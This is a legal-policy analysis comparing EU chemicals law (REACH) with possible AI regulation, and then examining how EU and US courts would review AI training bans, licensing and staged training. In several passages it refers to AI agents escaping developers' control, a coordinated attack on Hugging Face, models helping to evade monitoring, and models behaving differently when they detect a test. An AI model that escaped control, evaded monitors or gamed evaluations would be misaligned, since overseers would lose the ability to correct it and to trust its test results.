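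In the next stage, evaluation, ECHA must check at least 20% of the dossiers for compliance. In 2020, the Commission raised this minimum from 5%. National authorities investigate substances that worry them and can demand tests beyond the standard list.

Some substances then join a list of substances of very high concern, which has about 250 entries. The list includes chemicals that cause cancer or damage reproduction, and chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. As soon as a substance is listed, suppliers must tell business customers, and consumers who ask, when a product contains more than 0.1% of it. Listing does not itself prohibit any use of the substance.

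The Commission can move a listed substance into the authorisation system and set a date after which nobody may use it without permission. An applicant can get permission by showing adequate control, meaning that exposure stays below a safe level. If scientists cannot identify a safe level, as with many carcinogens, the applicant must instead show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Permission covers particular uses, and the Commission sets a date for reviewing it.

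Restriction is the most severe step and can apply to any substance, even one that has not gone through the other steps. It may limit a single use or ban manufacture altogether. It is up to the authorities to show an unacceptable risk that requires EU-wide action. One ECHA committee assesses the hazards, emissions and risks, and another assesses proportionality by looking at alternatives, costs and transition periods, according to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*.

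A member state that cannot wait may impose an emergency measure. The Commission has 60 days to either approve it for a limited time or order the state to withdraw it. France used this power in 2013 against ammonium salts in cellulose insulation, which can give off ammonia. A permanent EU restriction followed in 2016.

### What the courts have said

In *SPCM* (C-558/07, 2009), the Court of Justice upheld part of the registration system. Polymers, the long molecules in plastics, are exempt from registration, but monomers, the smaller molecules that link to form them, are not. Several companies challenged this in England, and the English court asked whether the duty covered monomers already bound into a polymer, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The Court of Justice held that it did, even though a bound monomer no longer exists as a separate substance.

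The Court also found the duty proportionate. It gave the legislature broad discretion, as in *Fedesa*, and noted that the number of monomers is limited and that companies can share data to reduce costs. A legislature drafting AI rules could use similar reasoning to require developers to register base models but not the thousands of customised versions.

Challenges to listing have not been much more successful. Makers of acrylamide, a carcinogen used to produce polymers, argued that listing it as a substance of very high concern was disproportionate. The General Court of the EU (2015) dismissed their action.

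At the authorisation step, judges have ruled against the Commission for being too permissive. It had authorised six uses of two lead-based pigments on condition that the companies using them report on possible alternatives. The General Court annulled that decision because the Commission had not properly established that alternatives were lacking, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The applicant bears the burden of proof and does not meet it if the authority is still in doubt about alternatives.

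The ruling in *Parliament v Commission* (C-144/21) went further. It concerned chromium trioxide, which is used to plate metal and causes lung cancer. In 2020 the Commission authorised several uses of it at many workplaces, although the application left gaps about workers' exposure, and attached conditions that required better data later. On 20 April 2023 the Court annulled most of the authorisation at the European Parliament's request, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*. The Court held that such conditions cannot make up for information the authority needs before it decides. The annulment covered three uses entirely and part of a fourth, according to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025). The Court let the authorisation continue for up to a year so that factories did not have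 to stop at once.

These two judgments interpret REACH, so they would not bind an AI regulator acting under another law. But if lawmakers copied REACH's authorisation rules, the regulator could not license a model before anyone had measured its dangerous capabilities, even if the developer promised to test it after release.

### An AI model under similar rules

The steps in REACH correspond fairly well to the ladder of AI measures.

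| Step in REACH | AI counterpart | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Disclosure to an authority | Company |
| Chemical safety assessment | Mandatory risk assessment, set out in a model safety report | Company |
| Evaluation | Outside testing | Authority, which can demand more data |
| List of substances of very high concern | List of dangerous capabilities | Authority |
| Authorisation | Licensing | Company |
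| National emergency measure | Timed pause | Authority |
| Restriction | Ban on certain uses, or a training ban | Authority |

Tonnage has no single counterpart in AI. It is a rough guide to exposure, since people are more likely to encounter a substance made in bulk. The number of users is a similar guide for AI, and it works for harms such as bad medical advice. Training compute is a better guide to what a model can do, which is closer to a chemical's toxicity. Compute is the better trigger for duties meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a single user could start a pandemic with a model's help, and a model could escape its developer's control before it had any users.

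Suppose lawmakers set steps at 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, each ten times the last, like the tonnage steps. A company plans to train a model, Heron, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Before training, the company registers the plan and describes its security, its safeguards and the results from its smaller models. Because Heron is past the third step, its safety report must cover more tests than a small model's, including tests in which people try to get Heron's help with weapons and to make it evade monitoring.

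Outside testers repeat some of these experiments and find that Heron gives expert help with laboratory work on viruses. The authority adds that capability to its list of concerns. The company can still sell Heron, but it has to tell its business customers about the finding.

A year later the capability requires a licence. The company cannot use the adequate control route, because nobody can say how many people a model could safely give such help to. It has to argue that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. That argument fails for a public chatbot, because a version of Heron without the virology knowledge would serve almost everyone equally well. Vaccine laboratories may have no substitute, so the authority grants a four-year licence limited to researchers whose identity it has checked.

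The authority could consider a training ban only if it could show that the remaining risk was unacceptable, for example because thieves kept stealing models like Heron and removing their safeguards. The evidence from the earlier steps would help a government explain in court why milder measures were not enough. It could also help the company if testing showed that removing the knowledge worked.

### Missing data and missed deadlines

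In practice, REACH's "no data, no market" rule has let companies sell substances with poor data, because a dossier could count as complete even if its data were inadequate. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, but in 2018 ECHA found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the nearly 300 dossiers it checked for compliance. ECHA tends to pick dossiers it suspects of having gaps, so the share across all dossiers is probably lower. Still, German authorities that screened registrations for substances above 1,000 tonnes reported in 2015 that more than half failed to meet at least one data requirement.

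The later steps are slow. The Commission has three months to draft a restriction after receiving the committees' opinions. According to a report by the campaign groups ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau, which e-mc2.gr covers in *Largest-ever ban on toxic chemicals in EU hit by 'extremely frustrating' delays*, the Commission has never met that deadline, and its delays have ranged from 13 to 47 months. The groups attribute 98,000 tonnes of pollution to late decisions. Most of it is lead from ammunition and fishing tackle, which ECHA estimates release about 44,000 tonnes of lead a year, so a 23-month delay accounts for some 84,000 tonnes.

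Euro Weekly News reported in *Spain could feel impact as EU's largest toxic chemicals crackdown falls behind* (2026) that the same groups found seven of the 22 restrictions the Commission planned in 2022 had not entered the process and another seven had stalled. The Commission's own count, from July 2026, is more favourable, with 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026). Both counts can be accurate, since a regulator can adopt a respectable number of restrictions and still adopt them late.

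Authorisation has a similar problem. The EU Ombudsman found that the Commission took more than 14 months on average to decide an application, against a deadline of three months, according to EcoPolitic's *European Commission was criticized for its slowness in withdrawing dangerous substances*. The delay benefits applicants, because a company that applied in time may keep using the substance until the Commission decides. An AI licensing law would have to specify whether developers could train models while they waited. Allowing it would leave the public unprotected until the authority decided, while forbidding it would mean that a backlog could halt training without any legislature having voted for a pause.

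### Restricting 10,000 chemicals at once

The largest test of the restriction procedure is the proposal to restrict PFAS, very persistent "forever chemicals" found in products from frying pans to semiconductors. Regulating them one at a time would be impractical, so the proposal covers some 10,000 compounds, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. A group restriction also stops a manufacturer from replacing a banned compound with a near-identical one. A developer could similarly evade a ban on an individual AI model by retraining it slightly and renaming it.

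Proportionality is harder to assess when a restriction is broad. Authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden announced their proposal for a universal PFAS restriction in July 2021 and submitted it in January 2023. The consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. ECHA's socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. REACH normally allows the committee about a year. *Polluants éternels* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that the law is due in early 2027.

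Much of the committee's work concerned exemptions. To keep the restriction proportionate, its draft opinion supported exemptions for uses that have no alternatives and where a cost-benefit analysis justifies an exemption, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. Slides by ECHA (2026) show that the committees did not evaluate eight sectors in detail, including sealing, printing and some medical applications. In March 2026 the committee could not yet judge whether restricting PFAS in certain sectors would be proportionate, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026).

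A training ban would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a general-purpose model has uses in almost every sector. Examining every use would take officials years, but skipping most of them would expose the ban to the objection that succeeded against the fipronil restrictions. That objection was that officials had not compared the effects of acting and not acting.

### A reform that stopped

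The Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH. An internal review board rejected its draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 environment commissioner Jessika Roswall told Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). Her reason was that industry needs "certainty and predictability" (quoted in Ranger, *EU REACH regulation*, 2026). The Commission can still amend the technical annexes with committees of national officials, for instance to require more data on low-tonnage substances. It no longer plans to make the larger change of requiring polymers to be registered.

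REACH mostly assesses one substance at a time, although people encounter many at once. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes a proposal, which could return through the annexes, to set an acceptable risk for the whole mixture and divide it among the substances according to how much each contributes. The same problem arises with AI. If a government tolerated a 1-in-1,000 chance of AI catastrophe per decade but let each of ten developers run a risk that high, the total would be close to 1 in 100. Testing models one at a time would also miss what they do together, as in the coordinated attack on Hugging Face.

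### How far the analogy holds

No prominent proposal appears to copy REACH for AI. The closest ones borrow from medicines law or from licensing in general. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop recommend approval stages for the most capable models, based on those of the US Food and Drug Administration. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue in *Licensing high-risk AI* (2024) that some AI systems should be unlawful by default until their developers justify them.

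REACH would be easier to defend as proportionate than either, because it requires permission only for the worst substances and only information about the rest. A small developer would file a short dossier, and the government would not need to prove a danger before requesting data. REACH's delays also come mostly in its later steps. A registration takes weeks, but the PFAS restriction began sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and is still not law. A government that relied on a procedure like that to stop a dangerous model would almost certainly be too late, so it would need something like the national emergency power.

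Another difficulty is that customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after the sale, whereas a chemical's toxicity stays the same. Rules like those in REACH would partly address this. A customer who uses a substance in a way the supplier's safety report does not cover must generally do its own assessment, and registrants must update their dossiers when they learn of new risks. Similar duties would cover a company that adapts a model, but not an anonymous person who downloads one.

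The lack of standard tests for AI is a harder problem. Laboratories test chemicals by internationally agreed methods, so two laboratories studying the same substance should get similar results. Evaluators have no comparable methods for dangerous AI capabilities, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Poor dossiers were common for chemicals even with good test methods, so a regulator should expect model safety reports to be worse and budget for checking them.

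The most basic difference between chemicals and AI models is that a chemist can make and test a few grams of a substance to learn how toxic a thousand tonnes would be, but a developer cannot test a large model this way because a small version lacks some of its abilities. A rule of "no data, no training" would therefore need an exception for tests. REACH exempts research and development on new products for five years, and ECHA can require companies to keep the substance under controlled conditions and away from the public. An equally broad exemption for AI would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

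A regulator could instead divide the training run into stages. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop at 10²⁵, test the model, and continue only if the results stayed within agreed limits. The tests would still provide little evidence about abilities that appear only in the last stage, so for those the authority would have to rely on how securely the developer had isolated the model.

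## Do the freedoms of research and business rule out a training ban?

The freedoms of research and business probably do not rule out a training ban, but a government would have to defend the ban as a restriction of rights as well as a precaution. The EU protects both freedoms in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal rank as the treaties. EU judges have allowed lawmakers to restrict business heavily. They have said much less about research, so it is harder to predict how far that freedom would protect developers.

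### What the Charter requires

Under Article 13 of the Charter, scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom "shall be respected". Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property.

Article 13 allows limits on research, though its wording sounds absolute. According to the official explanation, reproduced on the EU fundamental rights agency's page *Article 13*, research can be subject to the same limits that European human rights law allows on free expression. The Charter itself also forbids one scientific practice, the reproductive cloning of human beings.

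Under Article 52(1), any restriction of a Charter right must meet four conditions:

1. The law must provide for the restriction.
2. The restriction must respect the essence of the right.
3. It must genuinely serve an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect other people's rights.
4. It must be proportionate.

A training ban would need new legislation to have a basis in law, because the AI Act does not expressly let the Commission stop a training run. Preventing mass death is plainly a legitimate aim, so most of the argument would concern essence and proportionality. No aim can justify a measure that destroys the essence of a right. In *Schrems* (2015), for example, the Court of Justice held that laws giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromise the essence of the right to privacy.

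EU institutions must always respect the Charter, but national governments must do so only when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice interprets "implement" broadly, to include cases in which a government restricts a treaty freedom, such as the freedom to provide services, and defends the restriction as being in the public interest. The Charter would therefore probably apply to a national training ban that covered companies from other member states.

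### Business and property

The leading case on business freedom, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), concerned football broadcasts. Sky spent several million euros a year on exclusive rights to show Europa League matches in Austria, but EU law required it to let other broadcasters use extracts of up to 90 seconds in their news programmes. The public broadcaster ORF had previously paid Sky €700 a minute. Under the law, Sky could charge only the extra cost of giving access, which was zero.

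The Court accepted that this rule interfered with Sky's business, because Sky could no longer choose its customers or its price. But it held that authorities may subject business to "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest. The rule did not affect the core of the freedom, because Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights to others. Higher compensation would have been less restrictive, but it might have deterred poorer broadcasters from reporting on the matches, so it would not have kept the public informed as effectively.

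This reasoning would help a government defend a training ban, because developers could still sell their existing models and train new ones below the limit. A company that builds only the most capable models would reply that the ban destroyed its whole business. The result might depend on whether judges defined that business broadly, as developing AI, or narrowly, as developing the most advanced AI. *Sky* is less useful to the government at the balancing step, because giving away 90 seconds of football is a much lighter burden than giving up a line of research and production.

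Sky's property claim failed too. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Article 17 protects rights that have an asset value and a secure legal basis, but not "mere commercial interests or opportunities". Sky had bought its rights in August 2009, almost two years after the rule on news extracts entered into force, so it had no established right to charge more.

The profits from a model that nobody has trained yet are an opportunity of this kind. Chips and data centres are property, but a training ban would restrict only one use of them, and their owners could still use them to run existing models. Article 17 allows such restrictions where the general interest requires them. If the law instead made developers delete models they had already trained, they could argue that the state had deprived them of property and owed them fair compensation.

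### The Italian maize ban

In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld an Italian ban for which the government had given no reasons. The ban forbids farmers to grow MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU has authorised. Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer, planted it anyway. The authorities ordered him to destroy the plants and fined him a total of €50,000, according to the Court's press release *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026).

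Italy had used a procedure that EU lawmakers created in 2015. During a six-month transitional period, a member state could ask the Commission to exclude its territory from a crop's authorisation, without justifying the request. If the company holding the authorisation did not object within 30 days, the exclusion took effect. The company holding the MON 810 authorisation did not object.

In assessing proportionality, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave lawmakers broad discretion over modified crops and considered only whether the procedure was "manifestly inappropriate", according to its case-law digest for that month. The Court found that the procedure was not, for three reasons. Businesses could still import products containing the maize, and consumers could still buy them. The authorisation holder had tacitly consented. The procedure also gave member states more say over farming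 on their own land, while the EU kept control of risk assessment and trade.

The Court found no interference with business freedom, because the company had consented and Article 16 does not entitle other people, such as farmers, to do business with products whose sale or use the law has prohibited. The Court therefore did not apply Article 52, as the extracts in FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-364/24 and C-393/24 / Judgment* (2026) show.

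Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, reads the judgment as a move away from a "science-centric" model and as recognising that member states may ban cultivation for compelling political, social or economic reasons. That reading goes somewhat further than the ruling, because the Court declined to assess the provisions that apply when the authorisation holder objects. Under those provisions, a government must give compelling grounds and its ban must be proportionate.

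*Fidenato* therefore gives little support to a training ban that developers oppose. It would matter more if a developer agreed to withdraw a model, because a start-up that had built its product on that model might, like the farmer, be unable to rely on Article 16.

The comparison also raises a problem of suitability. Italy banned farmers from growing the maize but still allowed imports. An equivalent AI law would ban training in the EU but let companies sell models trained elsewhere. Customers would lose less but also be less protected, because a dangerous foreign model could still reach them.

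### One ruling on research

The Court of Justice enforced academic freedom against Hungary in 2020. In 2017, Hungary had begun requiring foreign universities to teach in their home countries as well. Those based outside the European Economic Area could award degrees in Hungary only if the Hungarian government had a treaty with their home country. The changes led the Central European University to move most of its operations from Budapest to Vienna, according to the European University Association's *Hungary*.

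According to the extracts in FRA's *CJEU Case C-66/18 / Judgment* (2020), the Court found that the Hungarian law threatened universities' academic work and could deprive them of the independent organisation they need for research and teaching. Hungary argued that it was protecting public order and preventing deceptive practices, but the Court held that the law did not meet those objectives. The law therefore breached Article 13 of the Charter, as well as the freedoms to found educational establishments and to conduct a business.

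*Academic Freedom in Europe* (2024) says the judgment sets "a high standard" for protecting academic institutions. However, Hungary lost because its law did not serve a genuine aim, so the Court never had to weigh research against a real danger. A training ban would fail for the same reason only if safety were a pretext, for instance if the law exempted a favoured national company for no safety reason.

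Kosta and Müller-Elmau (2026), in *Mapping Article 13*, describe this as the only EU judgment on the article so far and say that much of its content remains unknown. The Commission has announced plans to write the freedom of scientific research into a European Research Area Act, which might clarify some of that content.

The timing of the case is also a warning for developers, because the university won only after it had moved. If a court took three years to annul a training ban, an AI company might have lost its engineers and investors by then.

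### When the experiment is the hazard

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court weighed research freedom against an uncertain danger in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010), which concerned a law on genetically modified crops. The law required growers to report their fields to a partly public register and take precautions to stop the crops from spreading. If modified pollen reached a neighbour's crop, the grower might have to pay compensation despite having followed good practice. These rules applied to researchers as well as farmers. The state of Saxony-Anhalt argued that the risk of liability would make field experiments much harder or even impossible for universities.

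The Court upheld the whole law, although it gave research considerable weight. It reasoned that science serves society best when it is free from political expediency, and that research on modified crops usually helps protect health and the environment. It also recognised that some experiments cannot work unless the organism spreads, because they study how it interacts with its surroundings.

But the Court found that research could endanger the same interests. Risk studies and development work on unapproved crops may be particularly hazardous because scientists do not yet know how the organism behaves and may be unable to recover it if it escapes. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), a summary of the ruling, lawmakers have a "particular duty of care" while the science on long-term effects is unsettled.

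This ruling is probably the best judicial support for restricting dangerous AI experiments, though it does not bind EU judges. It is not a precedent for a ban, because the Court approved disclosure, precautions and liability, and stressed that genetic engineering remained generally lawful. The Court also noted that the law did not require precautions that were absolutely certain to work, since such a requirement could have amounted to a prohibition.

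The Federal Constitutional Court also referred to the EU's "step by step" principle for genetically modified organisms. Researchers start under containment and expand the release only if results from the previous step show that it is safe to continue. Developers could cite this principle to argue that staged training runs are a milder alternative to a ban, although staging works only if containment holds.

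### Is a company's training run scientific research?

Article 13 of the Charter protects scientific research but does not specify whose. The Hungarian case concerned universities and the article's separate guarantee of academic freedom, so it did not settle whether companies can rely on the article.

In the genetic engineering case, the Federal Constitutional Court applied research freedom to the rules on handling crops, except where those rules covered only commercial or similar activity. If EU judges took the same approach, they would probably treat an AI company as doing research when it trained a series of small models to test whether a safety method works, though training the final version of a chatbot is closer to manufacturing.

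Many large training runs are both research and business. A developer could argue that each run is an experiment, because nobody knows beforehand what the model will be able to do. But the maker of almost any new product could say something similar. Whether a training run counts as protected research may depend on why the law protects research. Kosta and Müller-Elmau list the discovery of truth, democracy and personal autonomy as three common justifications. If the purpose is to advance public knowledge, a company that keeps its results secret has a weak claim to protection.

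Whether training counts as research or business could affect how strictly judges review a ban. They usually give lawmakers wide discretion to regulate business. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), however, the Court of Justice strictly reviewed a law on storing phone and internet records because it interfered seriously with privacy, and declared it invalid. A developer would want the Court to review serious interference with research just as strictly, but the Court has not yet done so.

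### The AI Act's research exemptions

The EU's AI Act already exempts much AI research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under recital 25, the Act should respect the freedom of science.

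The exemption for work before release covers companies as well as universities. A developer challenging a training ban could cite it as evidence that lawmakers thought they could protect the public without restricting development. That argument is useful but not decisive, because the exemptions are ordinary legislation that Parliament and the Council can repeal. The two institutions could also reply that they adopted the Act in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in.

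The exemptions also do not define research for the purposes of the Charter. A company that trains a model partly for science and partly for sale falls outside Article 2(6), but a court could decide that Article 13 of the Charter protects the scientific part of its work.

The exemptions might make a national ban easier to defend. According to recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. A government could reply that the Act does not apply to development before release and so leaves that stage to national law. EU courts do not appear to have ruled on this argument.

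### A ban on all large training runs

Suppose the EU banned every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A university whose largest run uses 10²² FLOP could train a model with 10,000 times as much compute before it reached the limit. Researchers could still study existing models and publish their findings. The ban would therefore probably respect the essence of research freedom. A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP would be much harder to defend because it would stop much ordinary university work.

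Scientists could still object that some questions require a model above the limit, such as whether a safety method that works on small models also works on much larger ones. The ban completely blocks research on that question, even if it allows many smaller experiments.

The best argument for these scientists is that research is how society would reduce the uncertainty that justifies the ban. The Commission's 2000 communication says such research should continue. If the government forbade the necessary experiments, nobody could produce the evidence for lifting the ban.

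The government's best reply is that the experiment itself may cause the harm. A laboratory has to create a more capable model to find out whether it would escape. If the escape were irreversible, the result would come too late to be useful. The German judgment supports this reasoning, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that the danger can arise during testing.

The reply is convincing for experiments in which a new, more capable agent could reach other computers. It is weaker for a model that researchers keep on a physically disconnected network, and it does not apply to most research on existing models. The more precisely a government can identify the dangerous experiments, the harder it is to justify banning the others.

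### Exempting supervised safety research

A law could keep the same compute limit but let an authority approve individual safety experiments. The chosen level of protection would then determine whether the full ban is still necessary.

Suppose that 20 companies would each train one model above the limit every year, and that each run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk would be about 1 in 500 a year, and a perfectly enforced ban would remove it. If the authority instead allowed two safety experiments a year, and supervision cut the risk of each to 1 in 100,000, the remaining risk would be 1 in 50,000 a year. A government that tolerated a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have no need to forbid those experiments, but one that tolerated only 1 in a million could still do so, provided that it treated similar risks consistently.

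A recent case about a Hungarian radio station also supports individual assessment. Hungary refused to renew Klubrádió's right to broadcast because the station had repeatedly broken a monthly reporting rule, and national law required refusal however minor the breaches were. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2026 that such a refusal is proportionate only if the regulator has checked in each case that it is necessary, given how serious the breach was. Developers could similarly object that a training ban without exceptions leaves no room for individual assessment. The analogy is imperfect, because the Court was applying telecommunications law that expressly required proportionate criteria, and it would probably give EU lawmakers more freedom to set a general limit.

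An exemption also creates a loophole. Developers can describe many improvements in capability as safety research, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. An experimental model is also as easy to steal as a commercial one. The law would have to specify who may apply, how they must isolate the model and what they may do with it afterwards. German law on field trials of genetically modified crops already works somewhat like this. When the authority approves a release, it can set safety conditions for each experiment and location.

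The exemption would do little for business freedom, because companies still could not train large models for sale. But EU judges protect that freedom least, so the exemption would remove the strongest rights-based objection to the ban while keeping most of the ban's effect.

### Banning release only

A law could instead let developers train models of any size but forbid them to sell or publish those above the limit. Most research could continue. The main exception would be research by some scientists who release their models so that others can check and build on their work. They could argue that releasing a model is a form of publication, much as American developers might invoke free speech. Giving approved researchers access to the models would partly answer this objection.

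The effect on business could be almost as severe as that of a training ban. A company would have little reason to spend €1 billion training a model if it could never sell access to it. It might still use the model internally, for example to write software or design chips, so the law would encourage companies to keep their most capable systems to themselves.

Whether a release ban is a real alternative to a training ban depends on the danger the government wants to prevent. A release ban may protect almost as well as a training ban against biological weapons, provided that nobody steals the model. It protects less well against loss of control, because a model can escape before its release, as the agents at OpenAI did.

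## How would United States courts review AI restrictions?

American law has no general proportionality test, so a developer could not defeat a training ban merely by showing that a milder measure would protect people equally well. The outcome would depend largely on who imposed the ban. Judges examine the work of federal agencies fairly closely but defer heavily to Congress when it regulates business. They are much stricter with laws that restrict speech.

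Some areas of American law use ideas like proportionality. For example, the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Former Justice Stephen Breyer argued for weighing a law's benefits against the harm it does to rights, but the Supreme Court never adopted this as its general method.

### Does the agency have the power?

If the Commerce Department required a licence to train large AI models, a court would first look for a statute that allows the requirement. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still leave a choice to an agency's discretion.

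The major questions doctrine makes it even harder to restrict AI under old statutes. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed this test when it used a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. In the same year, the Court blocked a rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or regularly tested for COVID-19. The Court reasoned that the workplace safety agency had authority over dangers at work, but not over public health in general.

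President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it. The Act lets the government collect information about industry, which gives some support for a reporting requirement. It does not mention licences to train software, so courts would probably strike down a more demanding licensing rule based on it.

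A new statute would solve this problem. Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim recently tried to force a vote on a bill that would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Developers would have to share new models with the federal government before releasing them. This resembles outside testing more than licensing, because a developer can share a model without having to wait for permission to release it.

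Warner had proposed something similar in July, in a bill that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, but would not need the agency's approval (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would go further and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law.

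### How large must the risk be?

An agency with the power to regulate may still have to show that the danger is big enough to justify a restriction. The leading case is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace exposure limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level was safe and did not estimate how many workers the lower limit would protect.

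The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four of the justices in the majority wrote that OSHA must first find a significant risk. They said that a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a fatal cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well call it significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. They left the agency to judge risks between these figures and said that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

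Over a career of about 45 years, the median AI expert's forecast of extinction used in the break-even calculations comes to roughly 1.8%, and the median superforecaster's comes to roughly 0.2%. Extinction would kill everyone, so these are also the risks to each person, and both exceed one in a thousand. But an agency could not rely on the forecasts alone, because the justices required substantial evidence that a significant risk probably existed. They did let OSHA make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

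The Benzene case interprets one workplace law and does not bind agencies acting under other statutes. It still differs from the European approach, in which EU authorities choose their own level of protection, whereas the Benzene justices read the statute as requiring a minimum level of danger before OSHA could regulate. The missing evidence also delayed the limit of 1 part per million, which OSHA adopted again in 1987 after estimating the risk.

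### Predictions at the edge of science

American courts do not always require regulators to quantify a risk. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives for petrol challenged an order to reduce the additives gradually. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control additives that "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that this required proof of actual harm. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by five votes to four. It said it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is precautionary and the evidence is uncertain.

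The judges added that a smaller chance of a greater harm can endanger the public as much as a larger chance of a lesser one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about the Kalkar reactor two years later. But the American judges were interpreting the word "endanger", so an AI regulator could use their reasoning only if its statute had similar wording. The regulator would also need evidence, since the American court did not allow decisions based on hunches.

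In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court gave a more general reason for deference. When licensing power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Court unanimously upheld this assumption, holding that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions in its own field.

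That deference helped an agency that was allowing a risky activity, so it would also protect a regulator that decided AI was safe enough. *Loper Bright* does not remove it, because it concerns the meaning of statutes rather than findings of fact. Courts would therefore defer little to an AI agency on whether it may issue licences, but considerably on whether a model could escape its developer's control.

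### Reasons, alternatives and costs

Even a well-informed agency loses in court if it does not explain its decision. Courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the standard account of those words comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the road safety agency cancelled a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected manufacturers to install detachable belts and thought these would save few lives.

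The Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court can therefore set aside a rule because the agency ignored an obvious alternative. This test is similar to the necessity step but easier for the agency to meet. The agency must give a good reason for rejecting the alternative, but it does not have to choose the least burdensome rule. For example, if an agency imposed a timed pause on training without discussing stricter isolation of models, there would be a serious risk that a court would set the pause aside.

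In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the agency's mistake was to treat cost as irrelevant when it decided whether regulating toxic emissions from power plants was "appropriate and necessary", the test Congress had set. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. The benefits of reducing toxic emissions that it could measure were only $4 million to $6 million a year, although it expected the rule to bring at least $37 billion a year in benefits by also reducing other pollution.

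The Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. It said that an agency using such a broad standard must consider cost, including any harm the regulation might do to health. For an AI rule, those harms would include delayed medical research. Like the EU judgment on fipronil, the ruling did not require a formal calculation. In 2016 the EPA considered the cost and reached the same conclusion.

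Whether an agency must consider cost depends on the statute. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that OSHA need not compare costs with benefits when it limited cotton dust in workplaces, because Congress had already decided to protect workers as far as feasible. In 2001 the Court held that the EPA may not consider cost at all when setting national air quality standards. Congress could write either rule into an AI law.

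Presidents have imposed a separate cost-benefit requirement on agencies since 1981. Under President Clinton's 1993 order, an agency should adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs, and a White House office reviews the most important rules. Government guidance from 2003, which President Trump restored in 2025, recommends a break-even analysis when an agency cannot measure an important benefit. An agency regulating AI might therefore have to calculate a break-even probability for its rule. But companies cannot sue to enforce the 1993 order, and it does not bind Congress.

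### What Congress may do

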